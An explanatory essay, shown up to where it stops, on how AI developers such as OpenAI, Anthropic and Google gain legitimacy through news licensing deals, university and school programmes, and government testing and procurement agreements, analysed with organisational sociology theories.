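# How AI developers gain legitimacy through partnerships with trusted institutions

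## What legitimacy is and how one organisation lends it to another

AI developers are companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In recent years they have signed public agreements with news publishers, universities and governments. These agreements, generally called partnerships, can be licences, grants, contracts, testing arrangements or joint programmes. The other party is usually a trusted institution, meaning one whose approval carries weight because people expect it to judge independently.

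Both sides of a partnership get something concrete, such as money, software or text for training models. The developer may also benefit in a way that no contract lists, because people who know little about a young company may think better of it once a university or newspaper they respect has put its name beside the company's. Critics say this lets companies buy credibility. Defenders reply that respected institutions examine a company before they sign, so it deserves the better opinion. The agreements may also change little, because the officials and judges who matter most to a company focus on other things.

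Max Weber introduced the idea of legitimacy to sociology and traced it to conformity with social norms and formal laws. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) gives the definition most researchers now quote, which is a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of those judging it. Because legitimacy is a perception, it may not match how carefully a company actually behaves. It is also a judgement of the organisation as a whole, so a bank can remain legitimate despite isolated failures. Different groups apply different standards, so investors can see a company as legitimate while schoolteachers distrust it.

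Suchman co-wrote *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of 1,299 publications that drops "desirable" from his earlier definition because the word blurs legitimacy with reputation, which is about how well people like an organisation, and with status, which is about rank. Someone may dislike an AI developer and avoid its products but still regard it as an ordinary company with every right to operate, and only that last judgement concerns legitimacy.

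The same review sorts organisations into four states. An accepted organisation is one that nobody has examined lately, because nobody sees a reason to. A proper one has recently passed an examination. A debated one faces open disagreement about its conduct or purpose, and an illegitimate one has, in society's view, lost its right to exist. Deephouse and colleagues consider proper organisations less secure than accepted ones, because whoever examined them can do so again. They add that debate tends to start when an organisation moves into new areas, which describes AI developers fairly well.

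Legitimacy helps a company mostly by making people willing to deal with it. Many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with an illegal bookmaker, even at much better odds. Studies of non-profit organisations in Toronto found that those with outside endorsements and ties to other organisations survived longer, although organisations that attract endorsers may simply be better run.

### Pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy

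Suchman divided legitimacy by the reason people have for granting it, and the three types behave very differently.

Pragmatic legitimacy is support that people give an organisation because it serves their interests. The simplest subtype is exchange legitimacy, where people get something they want, such as a useful tool at a low price. Influence legitimacy arises when the organisation gives people a say in its decisions, for instance through a seat on an advisory board. Dispositional legitimacy arises when people treat the organisation as if it were a person of good character who cares about their interests. Pragmatic legitimacy is the easiest type to win, because a company can often pay for it. Keeping it takes continued good performance, and people can withdraw their support when they get a better offer. After a failure, organisations usually repair it by restoring the service and showing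 that it works again.

Moral legitimacy is support that people give an organisation because they think it is doing the right thing, whether or not they benefit. They may judge its results (consequential legitimacy), its methods (procedural legitimacy), whether its structure suits its task (structural legitimacy), or the character of its leaders (personal legitimacy). If a patient dies after a hospital has followed every accepted procedure, the hospital keeps its procedural legitimacy. This is one reason organisations care about procedure when outsiders cannot easily measure results, as is the case with most large AI models.

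Companies find moral legitimacy harder to win than pragmatic legitimacy, because audiences discount moral claims from a party that profits from them. A trusted institution such as a university can vouch for a company more credibly than the company can vouch for itself. Moral legitimacy is also harder to repair. Deephouse and colleagues describe a study of firms accused of using sweatshop labour, in which highly defensive replies slowed the recovery of legitimacy with the general public. They also describe an early experiment in which admitting a failing worked better than denying responsibility. When a complaint concerns values, proof of good performance does not answer it, and the firm has to show that its character or practice fits what people expect.

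An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people understand what it is and take it for granted, whether or not they approve of it. In the weaker form, comprehensibility, people can fit the organisation into a category they already have. In the stronger form, alternatives hardly occur to anyone. Office buyers in the 1960s, for example, had a saying that nobody ever lost a job by buying IBM; only choosing another supplier called for an explanation. A single firm can rarely create cognitive legitimacy by its own effort. Once it exists, it takes little effort to keep because few people scrutinise the organisation. It is hard to rebuild once lost, because people who have started asking why something exists do not easily stop.

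Pragmatic legitimacy is the easiest type to obtain and manipulate, and cognitive legitimacy is the hardest, with moral legitimacy in between. The harder types also last longer. The boundaries between them are loose in practice. Some researchers count regulatory legitimacy, which comes from satisfying laws and official standards, as a separate type, but under Suchman's scheme a regulator's approval can contribute to any of the three.

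### Can a company manage its own legitimacy?

Researchers of the strategic school treat legitimacy as a resource that managers pursue much as they pursue capital. Work from the 1970s and 1980s listed methods of gaining it, such as donating to charities, placing directors on one another's boards and collecting outside endorsements. From this point of view, a partnership is a deliberate attempt to gain legitimacy, and one may ask what an organisation gave up for it and what it gained.

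The institutional school holds that legitimacy comes from the surrounding culture, which settles what a proper bank or hospital looks like before any manager makes a decision. Mark Moore's *The Simple Analytics of Organizational Legitimacy* describes these theorists as seeing strong, fairly fixed social norms that organisations must satisfy or fail. Deephouse and colleagues quote the sociologist Richard Scott's objection to the strategic school, that legitimacy "is not a commodity to be possessed or exchanged". If so, "lending" legitimacy is only a figure of speech. A university that signs with a developer changes what observers believe, but it transfers nothing that it could take back. Suchman drew on both schools, which seems sensible for partnerships because the developer chooses whom to approach but not which institutions people trust.

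In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the founding text of the institutional school, John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why so many organisations have the same departments, plans and procedures when these often do little for the work. They answered that modern societies hold firm beliefs about what a rational organisation contains. They called these beliefs myths because people accept them without checking whether they are true in the particular case. An organisation that adopts the approved forms gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, even if its output is no better. Since the forms can get in the way of the work, managers tend to keep the two apart, a practice the paper made famous as decoupling. For example, an ethics committee may meet while the product team carries on as before. This need not be fraud, since the committee's members may believe in it completely.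 But the arrangement protects the organisation from questions about its conduct, and it would also protect a company whose safety partnership had no connection with its engineering.

In a 1983 article, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organisations in the same field become alike, a process they called isomorphism. One cause is coercion, when governments or powerful customers demand a certain form. Another is professional training, which sends people with the same habits of mind into different firms. And when nobody knows what works, organisations copy those that already look successful or respectable.

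Anthropic's vocabulary can be read as a case of copying. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) describes how the company trains its models on a written list of principles, called a constitution, by rewarding answers that fit the principles and penalising answers that depart from them. Abiri, a legal scholar, takes the comparison with state constitutions seriously, since in both cases the public can read and criticise the principles that constrain a power. But Abiri argues that the comparison fails on legitimacy. A private company drafted the document without any democratic procedure, so no political community stands behind it, and knowing the principles does not tell anyone why the model gave a particular answer. The word "constitution" also links an unfamiliar engineering practice to an institution that citizens already respect, which would be imitation in DiMaggio and Powell's sense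 and a bid for comprehensibility in Suchman's. Meyer and Rowan's harsher idea, of a form adopted for show, fits less well, because the company does use the document to train its models.

New industries have the greatest need to borrow established forms. Howard Aldrich and Marlene Fiol argued in 1994 that founders in a young industry lack two kinds of legitimacy. They lack cognitive legitimacy because few people know what the product is, and sociopolitical legitimacy because the public, opinion leaders and officials have not yet accepted the venture as right under existing norms and laws. A sensible founder describes the new product in familiar terms and seeks visible ties with organisations that are already accepted.

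Early American car makers took another route. Between 1895 and 1912 they entered public endurance contests, and finishing or winning one built legitimacy both for the firm and for the motor car in general. A car could break down publicly in a contest, a risk that most partnership announcements don't carry. Deephouse and colleagues also report that solar energy producers in Ontario formed collaborations with other organisations very quickly, contrary to Aldrich and Fiol's prediction for young industries, and that their later legitimacy owed much to those ties. AI developers look more like the solar firms than the car makers because they made many agreements early on.

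### How an endorsement works, and where it fails

An endorsement begins when a trusted institution agrees to be publicly associated with another organisation. It may agree after examining the organisation, for money, or because a rival institution has just done the same, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. An institution can also lose the trust it has. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which vouched for other companies' books, collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron.

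Next, an audience has to notice the partnership. Many agreements get no attention beyond a press release, and those do nothing for a developer's legitimacy outside the industry. Researchers have long treated the press as a body that confers legitimacy, and prestigious newspapers influence what smaller outlets cover. A publisher that signs with a developer therefore both endorses it and serves as a channel through which the public hears about endorsements.

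The audience must then infer something from the tie, such as that the institution has vetted the developer or that the two share values. Most people do this without much thought. The psychologist Leigh Tost distinguishes a passive mode of judgement, in which people accept whatever cues their surroundings offer, from an evaluative mode, in which they weigh the organisation on its merits. People normally judge passively until a shock or controversy makes them evaluate. Patrick Haack and two co-authors argued in 2014 that the public judges international governance schemes, such as the United Nations Global Compact, mainly by its feelings about the organisations affiliated with them, a process they call legitimacy spillover. It resembles the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing makes people judge another more favourably. The inference breaks down once the audience learns more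 about the tie. A contract to supply software implies no opinion about the supplier's ethics, and a reader who discovers that the institution received a large payment may conclude that it signed only for the money. Bad feelings can also spill over, so a scandal at either partner may hurt the other.

Lastly, the audience's judgement of the firm has to shift. To measure such judgements, Thaler, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, gave people in Germany invented newspaper articles about an organisation running a public service. The articles varied in whether a network of independent experts approved of the organisation or criticised it, whether citizens supported or opposed it, and whether it was a city administration or a private company. Readers rated, on a seven-point scale, how proper they thought the organisation was. The first experiment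 had 663 participants, and the service was a public consultation. Expert approval raised the rating by 0.49 points compared with criticism, and citizens' support raised it by 0.24 compared with opposition. Being a private company rather than a city administration lowered it by 0.23.

These figures overstate the effect of endorsement, because every reader had heard either praise or criticism from the experts. A follow-up experiment, with 1,203 people and a COVID-19 testing and vaccination centre, included readers who learned only that no expert opinion was available yet. Compared with that group's ratings, expert approval added 0.19 points and criticism on its own took off 0.28, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. When citizens supported the centre and the experts criticised it, the rating fell half a point below that of readers who had heard from neither. Private companies,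 including one that specialised in health care, scored about 0.7 points below the public administration, and praise and criticism affected their ratings no more than the city's.

So a good part of the 0.49 probably reflects the harm that criticism does. If the same holds for AI partnerships, which Thaler and colleagues did not test, a developer may gain less from a partner's praise than from the partner being unlikely to criticise it in public. The size of the private-company penalty matters too, since an endorsed company is still a private company. The findings may not carry over to real partnerships, because each participant read only one short article about a fictitious case. The experts in it also had no commercial tie to the organisation, whereas a real partner usually does. Repeated exposure over years might have a larger effect than a single article, or the commercial tie might make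 people trust the endorsement less.

Seeking legitimacy can also backfire. Ashforth and Gibbs (1990) warned in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* that organisations which pursue legitimacy conspicuously risk "protesting too much" and appearing manipulative. They described three ways of failing. The clumsy actor comes across as unethical, heavy-handed or insensitive, the nervous actor as dogmatic, intolerant or evasive, and the overacting actor makes inflated claims or reacts too strongly to small faults. The result can be a vicious circle in which organisations respond to lost legitimacy with more display, and so lose more of it. This is a problem for AI developers, because companies whose legitimacy is in dispute have the most reason to advertise respectable partners and also the most suspicious audiences. An announcement that would pass without remark from an old publishing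 house may look like a tactic from a developer in the middle of a lawsuit.

### One university, four audiences

Suppose a public university buys every student an account with one AI developer, as some universities have done. The university is respected, the partnership is highly visible, and four groups draw conclusions from it.

Students get a service that would otherwise cost them money, which gives the developer pragmatic legitimacy at once. Some will also make a moral judgement, either that equal access is fairer than leaving good tools to those who can pay, or that the university is encouraging them to skip the thinking they came for. Cognitive legitimacy doesn't depend on their opinion. After a year the account is as ordinary as a library card, and "AI" on that campus means the developer's product. Students may take the habit into their jobs, where choosing a different product would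 then need explaining.

For teaching staff, the pragmatic balance is mixed, because the tool helps them prepare courses but also leaves them unsure who wrote their students' essays. Their moral judgement is likely to be procedural, based on whether the university consulted them before signing and whether they may still criticise the developer or refuse its product in their own courses. A lecturer who thinks the tool is excellent could still regard the deal as illegitimate on these grounds.

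Parents rely most on the university's name because they know the least about the developer. Many will assume that somebody checked the product for safety and privacy, and will therefore believe the developer has good character. This is dispositional legitimacy gained through the university. It is fragile, because a news story about a data leak would lead parents to ask who checked the product.

None of this should matter to a data protection regulator, which has to check whether the processing of student data is lawful and whether the contract contains the required safeguards. But its officials have limited time, and they may reasonably assume that a large public university has competent lawyers. It is unclear whether that assumption makes them look less closely, but the developer would benefit if it did.

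The four groups differ in their ideas of what is right as well as in their interests. Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer (2017) argue in *When Orders of Worth Clash* that such differences make moral legitimacy hard to establish, because an organisation has no single standard to meet. Organisations and their audiences have to argue it out, and Reinecke and colleagues expect these arguments to end in one of three kinds of truce: transcendence, compromise or antagonism. At the university, a compromise might keep the accounts but publish the contract and let lecturers opt out. Under antagonism, the two sides would go on disagreeing while the accounts stayed in use. The developer would probably be content with that, because people would become familiar with the accounts even if they resented them.

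For public policy, the most important consequence of legitimacy is more favourable treatment by officials. Deephouse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that regulators may give some prominent and reputable organisations only pro forma scrutiny, so that official approval reflects habit more than examination. Together with the steps of endorsement, this gives a causal chain: a partnership raises a developer's perceived legitimacy, which leads officials and courts to treat the developer more favourably. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes a similar path in law, in which courts come to accept organisations' own compliance structures as evidence of compliance. A partnership can improve a developer's image in surveys without changing any official's decision. Officials may also go easy on a developer because their own agency depends on its software, even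 if the public thinks no better of it than before. Favourable treatment of a partnered firm is therefore weak evidence for the chain unless perceived legitimacy rose first and there is some sign that officials acted on it.

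## What AI developers have agreed with publishers, universities and governments

How much credibility a developer can gain from a partnership depends partly on what its partner agreed to do. A newspaper can sell its articles without forming any opinion of the model that will use them, while a government laboratory that tests a model before release has to judge it, at least on the dangers it tests for. Companies use the word "partnership" for both kinds of agreement and for many in between.

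### News publishers

Developers want news articles for two purposes, training and display. In training, a model learns from very large amounts of text. In display, a chatbot answers a question about current events by fetching recent articles and writing a response from them, ideally with a link. A licence may cover either or both. In July 2023, the Associated Press (AP) licensed its archive back to 1985 to OpenAI for training, according to Press Gazette, a British trade paper that tracks such agreements. Le Monde's 2025 agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company, allows display but excludes training.

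The largest known licence is the one OpenAI signed with News Corp in May 2024. It covers current and archived articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *The Sun*, *The Australian* and other titles, but nothing from News Corp's other businesses. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), OpenAI may display the articles in answers to users' questions and use them to improve its products, and News Corp will share its journalistic expertise. The companies did not announce a price, but *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported a figure of more than $250 million over five years.

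Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, called Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and his team "principled partners". Selling articles did not require this praise, which adds to OpenAI's personal legitimacy. Readers can discount it because Thomson was speaking as a seller, but some people will hear that the owner of *The Times* trusts OpenAI without learning what OpenAI paid.

The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI dates from February 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT users get extended summaries of Guardian articles, with attribution and links, and the Guardian rolls out ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organisations, across its business. OpenAI disclosed no sum, though Press Gazette reports that the Guardian receives compensation. OpenAI also mentioned that the paper began over two centuries ago as the *Manchester Guardian*, which helps explain why the company would want people to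 know about the agreement.

One day earlier, the Guardian had joined thirteen other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Anna Bateson, chief executive of Guardian Media Group, said the Guardian had signed agreements with many partners to secure fair payment, and she accused Cohere of "brazen theft". She did not name OpenAI, but anyone who followed both stories would conclude that some AI companies pay for journalism while others steal it, and that OpenAI was one of those that pay. OpenAI gained this moral advantage while other newspapers were suing it on much the same grounds.

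*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its backer Microsoft in December 2023, after nine months of negotiation had failed. In May 2025 it licensed its articles, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon, which can use them to train its own models and can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year, close to 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, told staff that the deal followed from a long-held principle that "high-quality journalism is worth paying for", which the paper would defend through contracts or the courts. She was endorsing Amazon's payment for journalism rather than the answers Alexa gives.

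Most other licences seem to be much smaller. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. According to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list that a public relations firm compiles largely from press reports, OpenAI pays the *Financial Times* $5 million to $10 million a year and the German publisher Axel Springer about $13 million. The list gives figures for only about one deal in five, and the parties have not confirmed most of those figures. The British magazine publisher Future told investors that its OpenAI deal was "not financially material". Some newer agreements base payment on use. Amazon pays Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, according to how much of Reach's content Amazon's products use, and Prorata.ai, a start-up with its own answer engine, shares half its revenue with publishers.

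The agreements usually run for fixed periods. News Corp and Le Monde signed with OpenAI for five years, Axel Springer and the news site Axios for three, and the AP for two. When OpenAI announced the News Corp and Guardian deals, it did not explain how either party could leave early, or whether the publishers had accepted any limits on what they print about OpenAI. A publisher that leaves can stop supplying new articles, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from its work. One professor told the AP that its licence meant OpenAI could keep using the agency's archive even if it lost lawsuits and had to delete other publishers' text.

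Over time, licensing may matter most for cognitive legitimacy. Steve Hasker, chief executive of Thomson Reuters, said as early as March 2024 that a market price for news seemed to be emerging. Once publishers have price lists and standard terms for AI companies, those companies become ordinary customers, and contracts that would have been controversial in 2023 become routine.

Developers make other payments more for goodwill than for text. In December 2025 Google began a pilot programme with publishers including *Der Spiegel*, *El País* and *The Washington Post*, and by October 2026 it covered more than 400 publications. Press Gazette believes the pilot involves cash but does not count the agreements as licences. People in the industry have compared it with Google News Showcase, through which Google has distributed at least $1 billion since 2020. Many of them saw Showcase as a goodwill or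 lobbying measure.

OpenAI has also made grants. In 2023 it gave $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits for its software, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. In 2024 it funded AI training for 128 newsrooms through the World Association of News Publishers. OpenAI and Microsoft also put $10 million into a Lenfest Institute for Journalism programme that paid for AI specialists in American newsrooms. Giving a struggling newsroom something it could not otherwise afford is the most direct route to pragmatic legitimacy. Since the donor receives no articles in return, goodwill is presumably a larger part of what it hopes to gain.

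### Deals and lawsuits in late 2026

By December 2025, publishers had made deals with AI developers and sued them often enough for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism to launch a tracker of both, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) introduced. Comparing totals from different sources is not very informative, because their compilers group publishers differently and disagree on what qualifies as a deal. Press Gazette listed 41 deals and 23 legal actions at the end of May 2026, but one entry covers more than 500 publications that signed with Prorata.ai, and some of the litigants, such as Getty Images and the forum Reddit, are not news publishers. *Platforms and Publishers*, another tracker, had reached 100 deals and 704 news brands by February 2025. Everything-PR counted "more than 40" deals on 26 November 2026.

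Publishers kept signing agreements with AI developers and suing them in the autumn of 2026. Within three days in November, OpenAI signed agreements with the media division of the luxury group LVMH, which owns *Les Echos* and *Le Parisien*, and then with Groupe Figaro. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, sued OpenAI for $250 million over content from 19 publications, and four Canadian news companies sued Anthropic.

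Until late 2026, Anthropic had licensed no news. In August of that year, media executives said the company believed that fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, covered its use of publishers' content. On the night of the US midterm elections in November, Claude began crediting the Associated Press (AP) for polling data. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report in the trade magazine *Adweek*, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic had signed a paid licence with the AP just before the vote. Neither party has disclosed the terms. The AP was a natural choice for a company that wanted reliable data on election night, and also for one that was preparing to sell shares to the public and had never paid a news publisher. The reports don't show how much the second reason mattered.

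At least five organisations license their content to one AI company while suing another: News Corp, *The New York Times*, USA Today Co., CNN and Reddit. Thomson said on television in November 2026 that "principled companies want to have an agreement" and that News Corp would sue the others. He had also called OpenAI principled in 2024, and by now he clearly uses the word to mean a company that pays. CNN tried to reach a deal with Perplexity before suing it in May 2026, and then cited those talks as proof that Perplexity knew it needed permission. A developer that negotiates without reaching a deal may therefore be worse off than one that never negotiated.

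A few publishers have sued AI developers and later signed agreements with them. The clearest case is *Folha de S.Paulo*, a leading Brazilian newspaper, which sued OpenAI in August 2025. Its lawyer accused OpenAI of visiting the paper's website every day, getting round its blocks and taking its audience, and Folha asked the court to order the destruction of models that used its work. Nine months later, Folha and the internet company UOL announced an agreement with OpenAI, and the lawsuit ended. Everything-PR lists no other settlement between a publisher and an AI developer. Accounts of the terms differ slightly. *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?* (Christofoletti, 2026) describes a supply of journalism for training models, while Everything-PR lists real-time access for ChatGPT in exchange for OpenAI's software. Executives on both sides said that the deal would make ChatGPT's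 answers more reliable. Folha's endorsement helped OpenAI more than one from a publisher that had never complained, because Folha had recently wanted OpenAI's models destroyed.

*The Indian Express* was among several publishers that asked a Delhi court in January 2025 to let them join a lawsuit against OpenAI. The publishers pointed out that OpenAI had signed partners abroad but none in India. In September 2026 the Indian trade press reported that the owner of *The Indian Express* had licensed its content to OpenAI for about $3 million a year. The owner of *The Times of India*, which had stayed out of the lawsuit, reportedly got about $5 million. The companies have not confirmed either figure.

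Some publishers have also sued AI developers after partnering with them. *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* were among the first five newsrooms to receive AI specialists under the programme that OpenAI and Microsoft funded through the Lenfest Institute in October 2024. In September 2026 both papers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the companies had copied their articles, including some behind paywalls.

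All of these negotiations are taking place while the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI is undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that publishers were still waiting for a ruling on 10.8 million works. *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Richer, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department had taken OpenAI's side. If the court finds that training is fair use, publishers will have less to sell to AI developers.

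Publishers have meanwhile started to organise. In March 2026 the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Daily Telegraph*, Sky News and the Guardian formed Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR). Its aims are responsible use of AI, easier licensing and more control for publishers over their work, according to *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together*, a Columbia Journalism Review article by Emily Bell, who sits on the board of Guardian Media Group. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that more than 40 further members joined in October, including *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and the news agency AFP. The coalition wants common standards for licences, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). If it agrees on them, a licence on SPUR's terms would show outsiders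 that the developer had met a standard that many publishers share. That would support procedural legitimacy, which a private contract with undisclosed terms can hardly do.

### Universities and schools

For campus-wide accounts, by contrast, the university usually pays the developer. In February 2025 the California State University system announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff on its 23 campuses. OpenAI called this the largest deployment of ChatGPT by any organisation. The university agreed to pay about $17 million for eighteen months.

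That comes to less than $2 a month for each person, when an individual subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost $20. The products differ, many people with an account will seldom use it, and software companies have long sold cheaply to universities. But a price that low suggests OpenAI expected some of its return in another form, such as graduates who are used to ChatGPT. Other universities might also copy California State's decision, as DiMaggio and Powell would predict. Because the term was fixed, the university could leave by declining to renew, but by then lecturers would have designed courses around the tool.

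Anthropic started Claude for Education in April 2025 with campus-wide agreements at Northeastern University in Boston, the London School of Economics and Champlain College in Vermont. Northeastern's agreement covered about 50,000 students and staff on 13 campuses. Anthropic published no prices. It described Northeastern as a design partner, meaning that the university would help shape the product as well as use it. This ties the university's name to the product more closely than a purchase does. Anthropic also introduced a learning mode, in which Claude guides students' reasoning with questions before offering answers. The feature addresses the most common moral objection to chatbots in education, that they do students' thinking for them, and a developer can answer that objection more easily with a university as a partner.

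OpenAI also funds universities. Its NextGenAI programme, announced in March 2025, committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to OpenAI's software to 15 institutions, including Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Howard University and Oxford. Researchers get resources that most university budgets cannot cover, while OpenAI gets research that uses its products and a group of prestigious partners that few companies could assemble. The funding given as credits costs OpenAI less than cash would, because recipients spend it on OpenAI's own services. California State, which also belonged to the programme, became both a customer and a grantee of OpenAI within a month.

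In schools, the largest arrangement so far is with a trade union. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and a plan to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million, of which $2 million was in computing credits and other in-kind support, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. Teachers get free training, and their union gets a say in how AI enters classrooms, which it might not have had otherwise. The union is valuable to the companies because teachers are the people best placed to refuse the technology. Suchman would class the union's say as a source of influence legitimacy for the companies.

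Google has been more involved in the content of lessons. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026) describes four projects that teach the public about AI. The paper also came out of a partnership of this kind, since Lee works at Stanford University and Madaio at Google Research. One of the projects, Experience AI, offers free lessons for pupils aged 11 to 14. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, supplied the initial funding, expert advice and real examples, while the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing education charity, led the writing of the lessons. The foundation has since used grants from Google's philanthropic arm to support 27 partner organisations in 25 countries, and the lessons have reached an estimated 2 million young people. They cover subjects that a company might prefer to avoid, such as bias in AI systems, but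 they also present Google DeepMind employees as role models.

Google has more control over AI Quests, an online game for the same age group that it launched in September 2025. Google's own market research had found few teaching materials on practical uses of AI, so Google Research developed the game with the Stanford Accelerator for Learning and a design studio. Pupils work through adventures based on Google's own projects, such as predicting floods or detecting an eye disease that can cause blindness. At the end of each one, a Google researcher explains in a recorded video how the real team uses AI responsibly. More than 200,000 people finished a quest in the first six months.

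Lee and colleagues consider it a strength that pupils see uses of AI beyond chatbots, and flood forecasting is a better introduction to machine learning than most. But an eleven-year-old has no earlier idea of what AI is for, and Google's most admirable projects may supply that idea, with Stanford's name on the material. This makes it one of the more direct ways for a company to build cognitive legitimacy. Lee and colleagues do raise the problem of power, and note that Google is both a funder and a research partner in some of the projects. Corporate funding in this field dates back to at least 1989, when Andersen Consulting helped to fund the Northwestern University institute that became a founding centre of research on learning.

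### Governments

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the government's standards agency, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would research ways to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and the institute, working with its British counterpart, would advise on safety improvements. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

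Under these agreements, developers give the British and American government institutes access to their models and receive test results in return. No federal law required the companies to take part, and the institutes had no power to stop a release, so either side could withdraw. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

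A testing agreement most resembles the early car makers' endurance contests of all the ties in this section, because the partner may find a fault and publish it. It can therefore give a developer procedural legitimacy. But the testers look at particular dangers, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A good result is not evidence of how the developer obtained its training data or treats its users' privacy, though the halo effect could lead people to assume it is. Taking part also makes a developer look responsible, whatever the testers find.

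The memoranda that developers sign with national governments contain fewer commitments. The United Kingdom signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, on how Claude might improve public services, and one with OpenAI in July 2025. The OpenAI memorandum covered possible investment in data centres, uses of AI in areas such as education and justice, and more sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. Neither memorandum is legally binding, and neither committed the government to buy anything. The developer immediately gets a minister's public signature, which supports moral legitimacy if people take it as approval, and cognitive legitimacy if they conclude that the company is now one of the firms that governments routinely deal with.

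Procurement contracts do commit money, although often less than the headlines suggest. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement to develop prototypes of AI tools for national security, with a ceiling of $200 million over two years. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI received awards with the same ceiling. The ceiling is the most the department may spend, and it can order much less. The department gets models and engineers' time, and the company gets revenue and a reputation for being good enough for sensitive work, which other cautious buyers notice. By April 2026, however, Anthropic and the department were in open conflict over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026).

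Some AI companies have offered their software to the federal government for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and within days Anthropic made a $1 offer that also covered Congress and the courts. These deals gave the companies users inside institutions that may one day regulate them. After the year ends, an agency has to either find a budget for the software or take it away from staff who are used to it.

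### Purchases, grants and examinations

| Agreement | Who pays | Type | Does the partner examine the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, reportedly over $250m in five years | Purchase of articles | No testing announced |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | Amazon, reportedly $20–25m a year | Purchase of articles | No testing announced |
| California State University and OpenAI, 2025 | The university, about $17m in 18 months | Purchase of software | As an ordinary customer |
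| NextGenAI universities and OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, $50m in money and credits | Grant | Only if researchers choose to |
| Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google, from 2023 | Google | Grant and joint teaching programme | No, the foundation writes lessons |
| US AI Safety Institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | No sale | Testing | Yes, before and after release |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | No sale | Statement of intent | Only through separate testing |
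| US Department of Defense and Anthropic, 2025 | The government, up to $200m | Purchase of services | As an ordinary customer |

Who pays affects how much an endorsement should count. A university that spends its own money on a product has some reason to check that it works and protects students' data, so its decision is weak evidence of quality. A publisher is the seller, so it checks the price, the links and the use of its articles, and it need not care whether the model is safe. A grant recipient has the least reason to examine the donor's product, although some academic researchers who receive credits will use them to look for its faults.

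Only the testing agreements are meant to examine the models, and probably few members of the public know about them. ChatGPT users, by contrast, see a newspaper's name beneath an answer, and students get their accounts from their university. If people mostly judge legitimacy passively, as Tost argues, then the partners that most improve a developer's public image are mainly ones that never had to test its models.

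## Three views of what the partnerships do

Most partners never test the models. Whether that matters depends on what partnerships do for a developer, and people who study them disagree. On the earned-trust view, partnerships reflect real vetting and expose the developer to useful outside scrutiny. On the capture view, developers use partnerships to gain credibility, and the institutions that ought to scrutinise them grow weaker. On the limited-effect view, partnerships change little because officials and judges respond to law, evidence and political interest. Few scholars hold any of these views in pure form.

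### The earned-trust view

A university or newspaper can spend a century building a reputation and lose much of it through one bad association. Supporters of the earned-trust view expect such institutions to know this and choose their partners carefully. Some publishers clearly do. The Guardian, for example, signed with OpenAI and sued Cohere. Robert Thomson of News Corp told investors in February 2024, three months before the company signed with OpenAI, that it preferred "wooing not suing", but that anyone who reused its articles without approval was stealing, Press Gazette reported. A publisher that sells to developers who ask permission and sues those who don't gives every developer a reason to ask. On this view, developers that ask have earned any public trust they gain by doing so.

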